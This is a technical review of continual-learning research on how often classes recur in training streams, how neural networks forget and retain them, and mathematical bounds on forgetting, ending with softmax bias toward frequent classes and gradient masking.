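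The most reliable method was gradient descent without momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) and with gradient masking, which prevents an experience from changing the output weights of classes it doesn't contain. The later experiments, including those on frequency and width, used this combination, so their networks had somewhat more protection against forgetting than plain training provides. Networks trained with common optimisers could also accumulate knowledge without masking, but their results depended more on the optimiser's settings.

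In the equal-frequency streams with two CIFAR-100 classes per experience, the network reached more than half the accuracy of shuffled training within 1,000 experiences if classes returned in more than one in ten experiences. It learned more slowly at lower frequencies.

A frequency of 0.1 corresponds to twenty classes, so a network that recognised only the two it had just trained on could get at most 10% of the test pictures right. Shuffled training reached 40% on all hundred classes and presumably does no worse on twenty, so half of its accuracy is at least 20%. The network must therefore have retained a good deal about absent classes.

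The experiment cannot fully separate the effect of a class's frequency from the effect of its total amount of training. With twenty classes, each appears about 100 times in 1,000 experiences, and with a hundred classes only about 20 times. Lesort and colleagues expected the rarer classes to need longer streams to approach the accuracy of shuffled training. Their results show accuracy after 1,000 experiences, when a class with a low score may still have been improving.

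Training longer on each experience teaches the network more about the current classes but gives it more time to forget the others. With two CIFAR-10 classes per experience, additional epochs improved overall accuracy up to a point, after which the network forgot more than it learned. The network may therefore retain a class under one training schedule but forget it under another, even if the class appears equally often in both.

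### Frequent and rare classes in the same stream

Lesort and colleagues gave the hundred CIFAR-100 classes widely different frequencies and drew ten classes for each experience. Only the most frequent classes improved as the stream went on.

They also varied the network's width, the number of features each layer computes. The first five rows of the table give average accuracy over the last 100 of 1,000 experiences. The last two rows are calculations added here for comparison.

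| | Frequency 0.0001 to 0.001 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 1 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 15.4% | 41.4% |
| Width 2 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 18.2% | 43.8% |
| Width 4 | 0.0% | 0.4% | 22.3% | 44.2% |
| Width 8 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 26.4% | 44.5% |
| Width 16 | 0.0% | 1.6% | 32.0% | 45.9% |
| *Expected appearances in 1,000 experiences* | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 10 to 100 | 100 to 1,000 |
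| *Accuracy with complete forgetting* | 0.01 to 0.08% | 0.08 to 0.8% | 0.8 to 8% | 8 to 80% |

The last row follows a reference line in Lesort and colleagues' charts. The line shows the average accuracy for a network that gets 80% of a class right while the class is present and none of it right while the class is absent. For a class with a frequency of 0.05, that average would be 4%.

In the band from 0.01 to 0.1, even the narrowest network is well above this line, so it retained something between a class's appearances. From 0.001 to 0.01, only the widest network is above it. In the most frequent band, 41.4% could in principle come largely from classes that happened to be present. However, the charts show that the network did better overall than complete forgetting would allow, though far worse than a network that never forgets.

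The zeros in the first column are weak evidence about retention. A class with a frequency of 0.0005 has about a 61% chance of never appearing in 1,000 experiences, so in many cases the network had nothing to forget. A proper test would need a much longer stream, since a class with a frequency of 0.001 takes about 100,000 experiences to return a hundred times.

Making the network sixteen times as wide more than doubled accuracy on classes with frequencies between 0.01 and 0.1, but added only 4.5 points in the most frequent band. The paper's text places most of the improvement between 0.001 and 0.01, but its figures show it one band higher. Width therefore helps most with classes that appear a few dozen times and that the network partly forgets between appearances. Adding layers had little effect in a separate test on CIFAR-10.

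The frequencies of the other classes also seem to matter. Hemati and colleagues found much lower accuracy on infrequent classes in the streams described earlier, which mix frequencies of 1.0 and 0.1. The table also includes streams with larger shares of infrequent classes and results for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs. All figures are for plain training without masking.

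| Share of classes that are infrequent | CIFAR-100, missing classes | CIFAR-100, all classes | Tiny ImageNet, missing classes | Tiny ImageNet, all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.0% | 58.0% | 2.0% | 33.5% |
| 30% | 7.3% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 29.1% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 40.8% | 2.0% | 24.0% |

When half of the CIFAR-100 classes were infrequent, the network got 8% right on the missing classes and, by implication, about 68% on those present. Yet when all classes were equally frequent, networks reached half the accuracy of shuffled training at a frequency of roughly 0.1.

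The difference has at least two possible causes. The networks of Hemati and colleagues had no gradient masking, so every experience pushed down the outputs of the absent classes. Their infrequent classes also competed with classes that the network trained on constantly, whereas in the other experiment all classes were absent equally often. Neither paper varied these conditions one at a time, so it is unclear how much each contributes. A frequency of 0.1 does not guarantee any particular level of retention.

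### Equal frequencies, different gaps

The timing of a class's appearances can matter as much as their number. In *Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition*, Erden (2026) proposed a different kind of learner but also tested a plain neural network for comparison. The network trained on 200 blocks of MNIST images, each with five images of a single digit. Every digit had 20 blocks, or 100 images, so its occurrence frequency was 0.1. Erden changed only the order of the blocks, and repeated the experiment with EMNIST-Letters, a similar dataset of handwritten letters with 26 classes.

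| Order of the blocks | Final accuracy, digits | Share of accuracy kept until the next return | Final accuracy, letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same cycle of classes each time | 66.1% | 41% | 29% |
| Cycle in a new random order each time | 65.1% | 48% | 39% |
| Completely random | 58.4% | 46% | 34% |
| Four rounds with long gaps | 18.0% | 5% | 7% |
| All blocks of a class together | 10.0% | Never returns | 4% |

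With long gaps, each digit appeared in one run and was then absent for about 45 blocks. Final accuracy was 18%, compared with 66% when the same images appeared in a regular cycle. When all twenty blocks of a digit came together, the network ended at 10%, the same as always guessing one digit.

When the gaps between a digit's episodes were short, the network retained more as the stream continued. In the regular cycle, it kept only about 10% of its newly learned accuracy until the digit returned, measured over each digit's first three episodes, but the average over the whole stream was 41%. This network had no gradient masking, so knowledge can also accumulate without it. Erden attributes the improvement to many short cycles coming to resemble a slower version of ordinary shuffled training.

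Lesort and colleagues found a similar effect of gaps in their cyclic CIFAR-100 streams. Accuracy was lower when the cycle was longer, although the long-run frequency was always 0.05. Even with the longest cycle, 500 experiences, the network improved over time, and wider networks did better.

Small irregularities are less harmful. Making the gaps more even had no discernible effect on CIFAR-10, and it did not matter whether the 45 possible pairs of CIFAR-10 classes came in random order or in a fixed sequence. The fixed sequence is quite uneven for some classes, since it begins with the nine pairs that contain the first class and then omits that class for 36 experiences. That gap is nearly as long as the ones that made Erden's network fail, but a stream of 1,000 experiences repeats the sequence about 22 times, whereas Erden's stream had only four rounds. Lesort and colleagues also used far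 more images per appearance and reported the average over all classes, which could hide a problem with one of them.

How much a network forgets about an absent class also depends on what it learns in the meantime. When Lesort and colleagues removed half of the CIFAR-10 classes from their stream, the network forgot them slowly, over several hundred experiences, and the widest network seemed to retain them almost perfectly. The network already knew the five remaining classes well, so training on them probably produced small errors and therefore small updates. When five new classes replaced five old ones in the second half of the stream, forgetting was more like that in a standard class-incremental stream.

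Most of these experiments fixed each class's chance of returning in advance. None let a rare class gradually become common, or a common one rare, so it is unclear how quickly retention would adjust to such a change.

Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, also affects retention over time because it gradually weakens whatever training does not reinforce. In *Learning Under Forgetting*, Gao, Zhang and Sun (2026) trained small networks to associate 512 arbitrary identifiers with eight labels. All networks received the same training examples, but the extra examples of a selected group came early, late or evenly spread through training.

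| Timing of the extra examples | Probability given to the correct label, selected group | Other identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 42% | 51% |
| Even | 64% | 44% |
| Late | 72% | 14% |

These results are for a very strong decay of 1.2% per step. Under that decay, late practice preserved the selected group largely at the expense of the others. Without decay, the selected group did only about two points better with late examples than with early ones.

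In a related experiment, Gao and colleagues changed how often the selected identifiers appeared. Under the same strong decay, making them about 3.4 times as likely to appear raised the share of rare associations the network retained from 1.3% to 81.9%. Without decay, the extra practice made almost no difference because the network already retained nearly everything. These networks trained on mixed batches of identifiers rather than separate experiences, so the results show what decay can do but don't predict how much an image classifier would forget.

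Accuracy measured when a class returns can also understate how much was lost during its absence. *Reawakening knowledge* (2024) reports that large language models trained on documents in a fixed cycle first get worse at predicting a document, then begin to recover before it appears again. Some sufficiently wide and deep vision models did the same, but less strongly. Erden's regular cycle may show a slight version of this recovery. The plain network retained 41% of its newly learned accuracy when a digit returned, but only 17% at the lowest point during the digit's absence. When the order changed from cycle to cycle, the figures were closer, at 48% and 37%.

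### Retention over 500 experiences

Hemati and colleagues followed individual classes through streams of 500 experiences. Early in the stream, accuracy on the class they plotted dropped straight to zero whenever the class was absent. Later, the network retained more and more of the class between appearances.

When every CIFAR-100 class had a repetition probability of 0.2, plain training was about 25 percentage points less accurate than replay after 100 experiences. After 500, the gap was only about 7 points, because plain training's accuracy had kept rising while replay's levelled off. By then, a class that had appeared early in the stream had returned nearly a hundred times.

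Some of this improvement may come from changes in the stream. Under the first-occurrence distribution that Hemati and colleagues used, about 36% of the classes had not yet appeared after experience 100, compared with only about 4% after experience 300. The network had fewer new classes to learn later on, which probably also reduced forgetting. But in another test, they varied how widely the first appearances were spread. Accuracy on the classes seen so far differed between streams at the start but eventually became almost the same, so late arrivals don't seem to cause lasting damage.

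Raising the repetition probability helped plain training a great deal. It helped replay less, and above a certain level further increases hardly helped replay at all. This makes sense, since replay already supplies some of the repetition that plain training has to get from the stream.

To find out what had changed inside the network, Hemati and colleagues compared its weights at two points ten experiences apart. They created eight mixtures of the two sets of weights and tested them on data from the earlier point. As the mixtures moved toward the later weights, accuracy fell sharply near the start of the stream but only mildly near the end. Late in the stream, the network's weights could therefore change fairly substantially without it losing much of what it had just learned.

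They also measured how far each block of layers had moved from its initial weights. The first three blocks moved a long way during the early experiences and then levelled off, while the last two kept moving away at a steady rate. They attribute this to early layers learning general features and later layers adapting to the particular classes in each experience. A constant distance from the starting point fits that explanation, but it does not prove that the early weights stopped changing.

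A third measurement, centred kernel alignment, compares how two versions of a network represent the same pictures. Comparing versions 50 experiences apart showed that the representations became more stable over the stream, especially in the final layers, even though the weights in those layers were still changing. Different weights can produce nearly the same representation, so the later layers may keep adjusting while preserving most of the distinctions between classes.

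None of these measurements shows that stable layers cause better retention. An experiment could test this by freezing or resetting the early blocks partway through the stream, then measuring how well the network retains the missing classes.

### Repeated pictures and new ones

In the experiments by Lesort and colleagues, a class usually returned with the same pictures, so a network would train on each picture of a class with a frequency of 0.2 about 200 times in 1,000 experiences. A household robot that encounters umbrellas repeatedly would instead see new ones, or the same one from another angle.

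In a test on fifty Tiny ImageNet classes, random image distortions slowed learning with one epoch per experience but did not prevent knowledge from accumulating. With five epochs, mild distortions gave better results than exact repetition. Distortions only partly replace new examples, though, because a blurred or foggy picture still shows the same object in the same pose.

The slot-based streams of Hemati and colleagues are a better test because they use each picture only once. As classes returned more often, replay's lead over other methods, including plain training, shrank, but the other methods needed a lot of repetition to match replay. More frequent returns therefore help even without additional pictures.

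*Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) suggests that exact repetition can make what language models learn more fragile. It compares models trained repeatedly on one solution to each problem with models given a new correct solution each time they saw the problem. Further training on other material damaged the first group's skill, by 13.1 points in one test, but new solutions prevented the damage in every stage where the researchers tested them. The effect was large only when training reshaped a skill the model already had. When the procedure was unfamiliar, repetition mainly made the model learn it less well, and what the model did learn was fragile with or without repetition.

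If the same is true of image classifiers, streams that repeat identical pictures may underestimate how much a network would retain from varied, natural examples. But the datasets are also small and tidy, with CIFAR pictures just 32 pixels wide and only 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet. A real stream would include more classes that are easy to confuse, and its new pictures could differ much more from the old ones, which might make a returning class harder to recognise.

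## Mathematical accounts of learning, forgetting and return

A network can fail on a rare class because the class has not yet appeared or because the network has forgotten it. Experiments usually mix the two causes, but simple mathematical models can separate them. Some models also show how repeated exposure to a class could gradually build lasting knowledge of it.

### A learner that never forgets

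Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analysed a learner with perfect memory. At each step an item arrives at random, item i with probability θᵢ, and the learner stores its label for good. It is right about every item it has stored and wrong about every new one. To cause an error after n steps, item i must have been absent from all of them, which has probability (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ, and then appear, which has probability θᵢ. The expected error is the sum over all items:

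E(n) = Σᵢ θᵢ (1 − θᵢ)ⁿ

Hutter's items are things like words, but each can also be treated as a class that takes one example to learn. Suppose the household robot meets five common classes with a probability of 19% each and ten rare ones with 0.5% each, as in the earlier test. Its error after n examples is 0.95 × 0.81ⁿ + 0.05 × 0.995ⁿ.

| Pictures so far | Expected error on the next picture | Average class accuracy |
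|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38% | 23% |
| 20 | 5.9% | 39% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 60% |
| 500 | 0.4% | 95% |

The error falls quickly while the common classes arrive and slowly afterwards. After 100 pictures the robot makes few mistakes in daily life, although it has probably never seen six of the fifteen classes.

With an endless supply of ever rarer items, the slow phase never ends. Let the probabilities follow Zipf's law, with θᵢ proportional to 1/i^(1+a) for some a above 0. After n steps, items much more likely than 1/n have almost certainly arrived, and items much less likely than 1/n contribute little each. Hutter shows that items with a probability near 1/n dominate the error. There are roughly n^(1/(1+a)) of them, and each contributes an error of the order of 1/n. The total is therefore proportional to

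n^(1/(1+a)) × 1/n = n^(−a/(1+a))

The error follows a power law. If a is 1, it falls as 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as much data. If a is 0.1, halving it takes about 2,000 times as much. Even when the class probabilities fall exponentially with rank, the error falls only as 1/n. With a finite number of classes, the error eventually falls exponentially, but only once the rarest class has probably appeared in the data.

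Hutter's learner forgets nothing, so protection against forgetting cannot remove this part of the error. Generalisation could, but the learner does not generalise, because storing one item gives it no information about any other.

### Adding a constant rate of forgetting

The next model is an illustration and not a published result. Suppose that a network reaches accuracy A on a class whenever the class appears, and that its accuracy is multiplied by a retention factor r in every experience without the class. If the class has occurrence frequency ν and its appearances are independent, the probability that it last appeared exactly j experiences ago is ν(1 − ν)ʲ. Its accuracy is then Arʲ. Adding up all the possibilities gives the long-run mean accuracy:

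Aν Σⱼ ((1 − ν)r)ʲ = Aν / (1 − (1 − ν)r)

The table uses A = 80%.

| Retention factor r | ν = 0.5 | ν = 0.1 | ν = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 8% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 53% | 15% | 1.6% |
| 0.9 | 73% | 42% | 7% |
| 0.99 | 79% | 73% | 40% |
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% |

If r is 0, the formula reduces to Aν, which is the complete-forgetting line in the SCoLe charts. If r is 1, the accuracy is A at every frequency, as it is for the network that never forgets. Hutter's problem remains even then, because a class with a frequency of 0.001 has a 37% chance of not appearing at all in 1,000 experiences.

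Between these extremes, mean accuracy depends on how ν compares with 1 − r, the fraction lost per absence. It is half of A when ν equals (1 − r)/(2 − r), or about 0.09 for r = 0.9. The formula also counts experiences in which the class is present. During absences alone, mean accuracy is r times as high, or 38% instead of 42% at ν = 0.1.

The model also reproduces the effect of uneven gaps. With r = 0.9 and a frequency of 0.1, a class that returns exactly every ten experiences has a mean accuracy of 52%, compared with 42% for random returns. If it appears ten times in a row and then disappears for ninety experiences, the mean is only 15%. These differences shrink as r approaches 1. At a frequency of 0.2 and r = 0.99, regular returns raise mean accuracy by only 1.5 points over random ones, which may be why Lesort and colleagues saw no benefit from more even gaps.

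But a constant r cannot describe a network that gets better at retaining a class. In this model, expected accuracy is A when the class first appears, then declines towards the long-run mean and never rises. In the streams of Hemati and colleagues, retention improved as the network's representations became more stable, which corresponds to a rising r in the model.

Using a single average value of r can give the wrong accuracy when r changes during a stream. Suppose r is 0.5 in the first half and 0.99 in the second. A class with a frequency of 0.1 then has a mean accuracy of 15% in the first half and 73% in the second, or 44% overall, but putting the average r of 0.745 into the formula gives 24%. The value of r could also differ between classes, since the network has visited frequent classes more often by any given time, and it could depend on which other classes the network trains on in the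 meantime. Predicting r requires a model of how training on one thing changes performance on another.

### Fitting a task as a projection

*How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) analyses forgetting in linear models, which predict a number by multiplying each input by a vector of weights, w. A task is a set of inputs with their correct outputs, and the model trains on one task per experience. The model has more weights than a task can determine, so many weight vectors fit the task perfectly. Gradient descent, if it runs to convergence, ends at the one closest to its starting weights.

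Suppose that some weight vector w* fits all the tasks. The model's error is then the difference w − w*. A task constrains the weights only in the directions that its inputs span and leaves all other directions free. Training on the task removes the error in the constrained directions and does not touch the rest:

w(t) − w* = P(t) (w(t−1) − w*)

Here P(t) is the projection onto the directions that the current task leaves free.

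A projection never lengthens a vector, so training never moves the model further from w*, but the model can still forget. After training on task A, the loss on A is zero and the remaining error lies entirely in A's free directions. Training on task B removes part of that error and so changes the error's direction. If the new error has a component in the directions A constrains, the loss on A rises again. Evron and colleagues proved that training on two tasks in succession causes no forgetting, whatever the labels, exactly when every principal angle between the directions the tasks constrain is 0 or 90 degrees.

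The result requires strong assumptions. A single w* must fit every task exactly, which rules out contradictory or noisy labels. Training must run to convergence on a squared loss, whereas image classifiers usually train on cross-entropy for a fixed number of epochs. The features must also stay fixed, which Evron and colleagues justify by noting that very wide networks behave almost linearly during training under certain conditions. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends the theory beyond linear models. Still, the linear case shows that a model can accumulate knowledge over repeated visits without changing its feature extractor.

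### How fast forgetting declines

In this theory, forgetting after k experiences is the average loss on all the tasks seen so far. Evron and colleagues scale the data and w* so that the squared loss lies between 0 and 1.

If each task comes once and the order is unrestricted, forgetting can come arbitrarily close to 1. In the worst-case construction, consecutive tasks are so similar that each projection hardly reduces the error, and nearly all the earlier tasks constrain the error that remains after the last task.

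Repetition in a fixed cycle prevents this. For three or more tasks, T in number, and more than T cycles, they proved that forgetting is at most the smaller of

T²/√k and T²(d − m)/(2k)

where d is the number of weights and m is the largest number of directions that any task constrains. They also constructed cases with forgetting of at least T²/(24ek), where e is about 2.72. The guarantee is weak for short streams. With ten tasks, T²/√k drops below 1 only after 10,000 experiences, or 1,000 full cycles.

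When every task is equally likely in each experience, the factor T² disappears and the 2022 bound on expected forgetting is 9(d − m̄)/k, where m̄ is the average number of directions a task constrains. But d is very large in a modern network, so the bound could be useless there.

Evron, Levinstein and colleagues (2025), in *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back*, removed the dependence on d. They showed that fitting a whole task is equivalent to one step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified loss, defined for each task as half the squared distance from the weights to the nearest weights that solve it. Bounds for gradient descent therefore apply to forgetting. This gave a rate of k^(−1/4), but the constant is so large that the guarantee for forgetting becomes informative only after roughly 10,000 experiences.

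*Last-Iterate Convergence of Randomized Kaczmarz and SGD with Greedy Step Size* (Dereziński and Dong, 2026) improved the rate to k^(−3/4), and Dereziński and Dong reached 1/k soon afterwards. In October, *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) gave a proof of the 1/k rate that Schliserman and Koren call arguably simpler. Their bound on expected forgetting is 10D²/k, where D is the initial distance from w*. It becomes informative after about twenty experiences.

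No method can improve on the 1/k rate in the worst case. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025) proved this limit in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* and traced it to uncertainty about tasks that have not yet appeared, much as in Hutter's model. They also reached the 1/k rate by penalizing weight changes more heavily as the stream went on. The 2026 proofs show that plain training to convergence achieves the same rate in the linear setting.

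In 2025, Evron and colleagues proved that forgetting tends to zero in long sequences of randomly ordered tasks, even if no task repeats. They warn that benchmarks with random task order may therefore make it hard to tell what a method for reducing forgetting contributes, and that real tasks often change gradually. The warning applies to the generators described earlier, since most of them draw the classes of each experience independently.

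### A common and a rare task

In this invented example, a model with two weights learns a common task and a rare one. Each setting of the weights is a point in a plane. The points that solve the common task form a line, and so do those that solve the rare task. The lines cross at w*, at an angle θ of 30°.

After training on the common task, the model is on the common line, say at a distance of 1 from w*. Its loss on the rare task is the squared distance to the rare line, which is sin² 30° = 0.25. Further training on the common task changes nothing, because the model already fits it. Training on the rare task then moves the model to the nearest point on the rare line, which reduces its distance from w* to cos 30° = 0.87. Training on the common task again reduces the distance by the same factor, to 0.75. The loss on the rare task is now 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.14.

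| Visits by the rare task | Loss on the rare task after the common one returns |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 0.014 |
| 10 | 0.0008 |

Each visit leaves less for the model to forget the next time, which a constant retention factor cannot reproduce.

The error shrinks only when the stream switches from one task to the other. If the rare task has probability p in each experience, a switch occurs with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 0.5 for p = 0.5 and 0.095 for p = 0.05. Over 100 experiences, the expected number of switches is about 50 in the balanced stream and 9 in the unbalanced one. Each switch multiplies the squared distance from w* by cos² 30° = 0.75, so 50 switches leave less than a millionth of it, and 9 leave 7.5%.

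The rare task also has the loss most of the time. The model always fits the task it has just trained on, so any loss is on the other one. With p = 0.05, the latest experience contains the common task 95% of the time, which leaves any loss on the rare task. Testing the model on the next experience would largely hide this, because that experience contains the task with the loss only when the task switches. A switch happens 9.5% of the time, and in half of those cases the common task returns.

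In this example, twenty common experiences in a row do no more damage than one, because they all constrain the same direction. With many different tasks, each can turn the error again, so a long absence can do more harm. The damage depends on what the intervening training changes as well as how long it lasts. That fits the slow forgetting in SCoLe when half the classes disappeared and the network kept training on classes it had already learned well.

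The angle between the tasks also matters. At 5°, the initial loss on the rare task is only 0.008, but each visit reduces it by only 1.5%. At 85°, the initial loss is 0.99, and a single visit removes almost all of it. In 2022, Evron and colleagues derived how forgetting depends on the angle when two tasks alternate. After each task has appeared once, forgetting is worst at 45°. By their formula, the worst angle falls to about 18° after ten experiences and 6° after a hundred. Nearly aligned tasks therefore cause little forgetting at first, but that forgetting takes the longest to eliminate.

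### Bounds for unequal frequencies

Most published theorems on random task orders assume that all tasks are equally likely. The exceptions give some idea of how much rarity harms performance.

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data*, studied tasks with two classes each. They assumed that one linear classifier could separate the classes in every task with a margin, and that training included a very weak penalty on changing the weights. Fitting a task is again a projection, this time onto the set of classifiers that get every example in the task right with at least a fixed margin. For tasks with equal probabilities, expected forgetting on the worst task is at most

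C · exp(−k/(4TC))

where C, which is at least 1, measures how hard the tasks are to separate. In a remark, Evron and colleagues note that the result also holds for unequal probabilities if p_min, the probability of the rarest task, replaces 1/T.

If C is 10 and there are ten equally likely tasks, the bound falls by a factor of e every 400 experiences. If the rarest task instead has a probability of 0.01, the same reduction takes 4,000 experiences. The rarest task determines how fast the bound falls because the bound has to hold for whichever task the model has forgotten most. Forgetting on the common tasks may decline much faster.

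For linear regression, Evron and colleagues noted in 2025 that their approach could accommodate unequal sampling, and Schliserman and Koren explicitly allow any distribution over tasks. Their 10D²/k bound on forgetting therefore covers a stream with common and rare tasks, but it averages over the tasks seen so far, so common tasks count more. They also show that when each task is a single equation, the expected sum of the tasks' squared errors after k steps is at most 9D²/k, but this sum weights each task by its probability, so common tasks again count more.

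One can derive a guarantee for a single rare task from this. No term in the total is negative, so a task with probability p has an expected squared error of at most

9D²/(pk)

The product pk is the expected number of times the task has appeared. With 90 expected appearances, the bound is a tenth of D², whether they took 180 experiences at a frequency of 0.5 or 9,000 at a frequency of 0.01. In this setting, the guarantee depends on the expected number of appearances, not on the length of the gaps between them. For a task with fewer than nine expected appearances, the bound is larger than D² and adds no information, because the squared error can never exceed D².

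These are worst-case upper limits, so a typical rare task may need fewer visits. They also assume that tasks are drawn independently with fixed probabilities, so they don't cover tasks that appear in bursts or become rarer over time. They don't account for competition between the outputs of a softmax classifier either.

### The amount of data per task

*Formalizing Forgetting* (Cao, Cheng and Shen, October 2026) analyses a learner that passes once through n examples of each task. Unlike theories that assume training to convergence, this analysis can show the effect of the amount of data in an experience. The paper defines forgetting as the average growth in the squared distance between the model's weights and the best weights for each earlier task.

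For strongly convex losses, which curve upwards at least at a minimum rate μ in every direction, their bound has two main parts once n is large enough. One comes from the distances between the tasks' best weights. It depends on the factor

q = 4(1 − γμ)ⁿ

where γ is the step size. More data make q smaller, and this part of the bound shrinks. It doesn't usually vanish, because with plenty of data the model ends up near the best weights for the last task, wherever the earlier ones are. It approaches twice the average squared distance between the best weights for the earlier tasks and those for the last.

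The other part comes from the noise in updates based on individual examples and grows in proportion to n. The whole bound may therefore fall at first, but it eventually rises. For convex losses without a guaranteed minimum curvature, and within the step sizes that the theorem allows, the bound depends on the amount of data only through a noise term that grows with n².

Cao and colleagues also trained small neural networks on six tasks in a row, because a rising upper bound does not prove that forgetting itself rises. One set of tasks used MNIST digits with the pixels scrambled differently for each task. The other divided CIFAR-100 classes into groups of ten. The columns for earlier tasks show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, since the network first learned each task.

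| Examples per task | MNIST, final accuracy | MNIST, earlier tasks | CIFAR-100, final accuracy | CIFAR-100, earlier tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 72.5% | +3.0 | 44.4% | −18.0 |
| 2,500 | 68.7% | −7.3 | 42.5% | −24.8 |
| 5,000 | 57.9% | −15.6 | 39.5% | −25.3 |

More data per task made the final network worse on both datasets, but the extra pictures themselves may not have been the cause. The network made one pass through the data, so more examples also meant more updates, and each update on a new task can disturb the old ones. In SCoLe, additional epochs on the same pictures also increased forgetting beyond a certain point, which suggests that the number of updates is at least part of the explanation. Theory by Levinstein and colleagues also supports this. They proved better guarantees for a limited number of training steps per task than they could at the time for training to convergence.

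In another test, two of the six tasks had the same classes but different pictures, as if those classes had returned once. Final accuracy averaged 23.6% on CIFAR-100 and 75.4% on MNIST when the repeat came immediately, and 21.7% and 73.6% when it came five places later. The theory is less clear about spacing, because the part of the bound that reflects distances between tasks favours either keeping similar tasks together or moving them apart, depending on whether q is above or below 1. That threshold depends on the 4 in the formula for q, which comes from inequalities used in the proof and not from the training process.

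Cao and colleagues assume that every task has the same number of examples and that the learner never revisits old data. Their results therefore cover only streams in which all experiences grow together, and leave open whether a single experience with 500 pictures of umbrellas would damage what the robot had learned about kettles more than one with 20. An experiment could test this by changing the size of one experience and keeping the others fixed.

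## Why predictions lean toward frequent classes

The linear models leave out the competition between classes in a softmax classifier. Its probabilities add up to one, so when training raises the probability of one class, it lowers the total probability of the others. These changes roughly cancel when all classes appear equally often. When some classes appear more often, predictions drift toward them. Analyzing this drift through individual training steps leads to different corrections than analyzing it through the class proportions that the network learns from its data.

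### How an absent class loses probability

For a picture whose correct class is c, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_c = −o_c + log Σⱼ exp(oⱼ)

We get the gradient by differentiating with respect to one logit, oᵢ. The first term gives −1 if i is the correct class and 0 otherwise. The second gives exp(oᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(oⱼ), which is pᵢ. The gradient is therefore pᵢ − 1 for the correct class and pᵢ for every other class. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient. An absent class is never the correct one, so every step pushes its logit down in proportion to the probability the network still gives it.

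In an invented example, a network has only biases, all starting at zero, and a learning rate of 0.1. It is trained on equal numbers of cups and plates, and never on fire extinguishers.

| Pictures so far | Fire extinguisher's bias minus the cup's | Probability of fire extinguisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33% |
| 10 | −0.4 | 25% |
| 100 | −2.0 | 6.3% |
| 1,000 | −4.3 | 0.67% |
| 10,000 | −6.6 | 0.067% |

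The decline slows down but never stops, and each tenfold increase in the length of the absence widens the gap by about 2.3.

Recovery is much faster. After 1,000 pictures, a fire extinguisher would produce a gradient of −0.993 for its own class, about 150 times as large as the gradient from one cup. About 32 fire extinguishers in a row would make the biases equal again. This may be one reason a few examples can restore a class that the network seemed to have forgotten.

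If fire extinguishers are mixed in with the other pictures, the pushes toward and away from that class balance when the network's average probability for the class equals the class's share of the training pictures. This holds for any softmax classifier with biases that has reached a minimum of its unpenalised loss. Such a network has learned how common each class is as well as what it looks like.

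In a full network, each step also subtracts ηpᵢz, a multiple of the current picture's features, from the weight vector of an absent class i. In many image networks, features are never negative, so this subtraction either lowers the class's logit on other pictures, including pictures of the class itself, or leaves it unchanged.

Training also changes the features. The gradient with respect to z is Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)Aᵢ, so a training step pushes the current picture's features toward the weights of its own class and away from those of all the others. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) derives a similar term for a classifier shared between old and new classes. Unless the learner masks the old classes, their target is zero on every new picture, which suppresses features that once helped to recognise those classes.

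In 2021, Lesort and colleagues plotted the output layer after five experiences with two CIFAR-10 classes each. The last two classes had noticeably longer weight vectors and larger biases than the others. During the final experience, the biases of the two classes learned just before it changed most. Those classes still had high probabilities when the new ones arrived, so the gradient steps against them were the largest.

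### Masking the absent classes

Gradient masking stops this push by removing the absent classes from the softmax. In their 2022 experiments, Lesort and colleagues replaced the logit of every class missing from the current batch with minus one billion. The exponential of that number is effectively zero, so those classes get no probability and their output weights get no gradient.

In the earlier example with logits of 2 for cup, 1 for plate and 0 for fire extinguisher, masking the fire extinguisher changes the probabilities to 0.73 for cup and 0.27 for plate. With a learning rate of 0.1, the cup's bias rises by 0.027 and the plate's falls by the same amount. The fire extinguisher's bias does not change.

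This method learns nothing from a batch that contains only one class, because that class gets a probability of one whatever the picture shows, which makes the loss zero. In 2021, Lesort and colleagues had instead blocked weight updates. Their single masking changes only the weight vector of the correct class and can train on a stretch of the stream with one class. Their group masking allows changes to the weight vectors of all the classes in the batch.

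Masking has a more general drawback, because it removes useful comparisons along with the harmful push. Suppose red vases and fire extinguishers never appear in the same batch. The network might misclassify a picture of a vase by giving it a logit of 4 for vase and 5 for fire extinguisher. The masked loss doesn't include the fire extinguisher's logit, so it doesn't penalize this mistake. Lesort and colleagues call this interference. They looked for it by measuring the angles between each class's features and the weight vectors of the other classes, and in one experiment they found a high risk of confusing one class with two others.

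How much this matters depends on the stream. In SCoLe, most pairs of classes eventually appear together, whereas in a class-incremental stream without replay, classes from different experiences never do. Masking also protects only the output layer. The feature extractor keeps changing, so an unchanged weight vector can end up applied to features that no longer represent what they did.

### Updating only after mistakes

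Training on a picture of a cup lowers the fire extinguisher's logit even when the network already recognises the cup, because the probability of "cup" never quite reaches one. Two rules in *Mistake gating leads to energy and memory efficient continual learning* (Pache and van Rossum, 2026) skip many of these updates. Under the pure rule, the network changes only when it misclassifies the current picture, as in the perceptron, an early type of neural network. The memorised rule also updates the network on any picture it has misclassified before, which requires storing one yes-or-no value per picture.

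Either rule shifts training toward rare classes without any estimate of class frequencies. A network biased toward predicting cups makes few mistakes on cups and many on fire extinguishers, so fire extinguishers account for a larger share of the updates than of the pictures.

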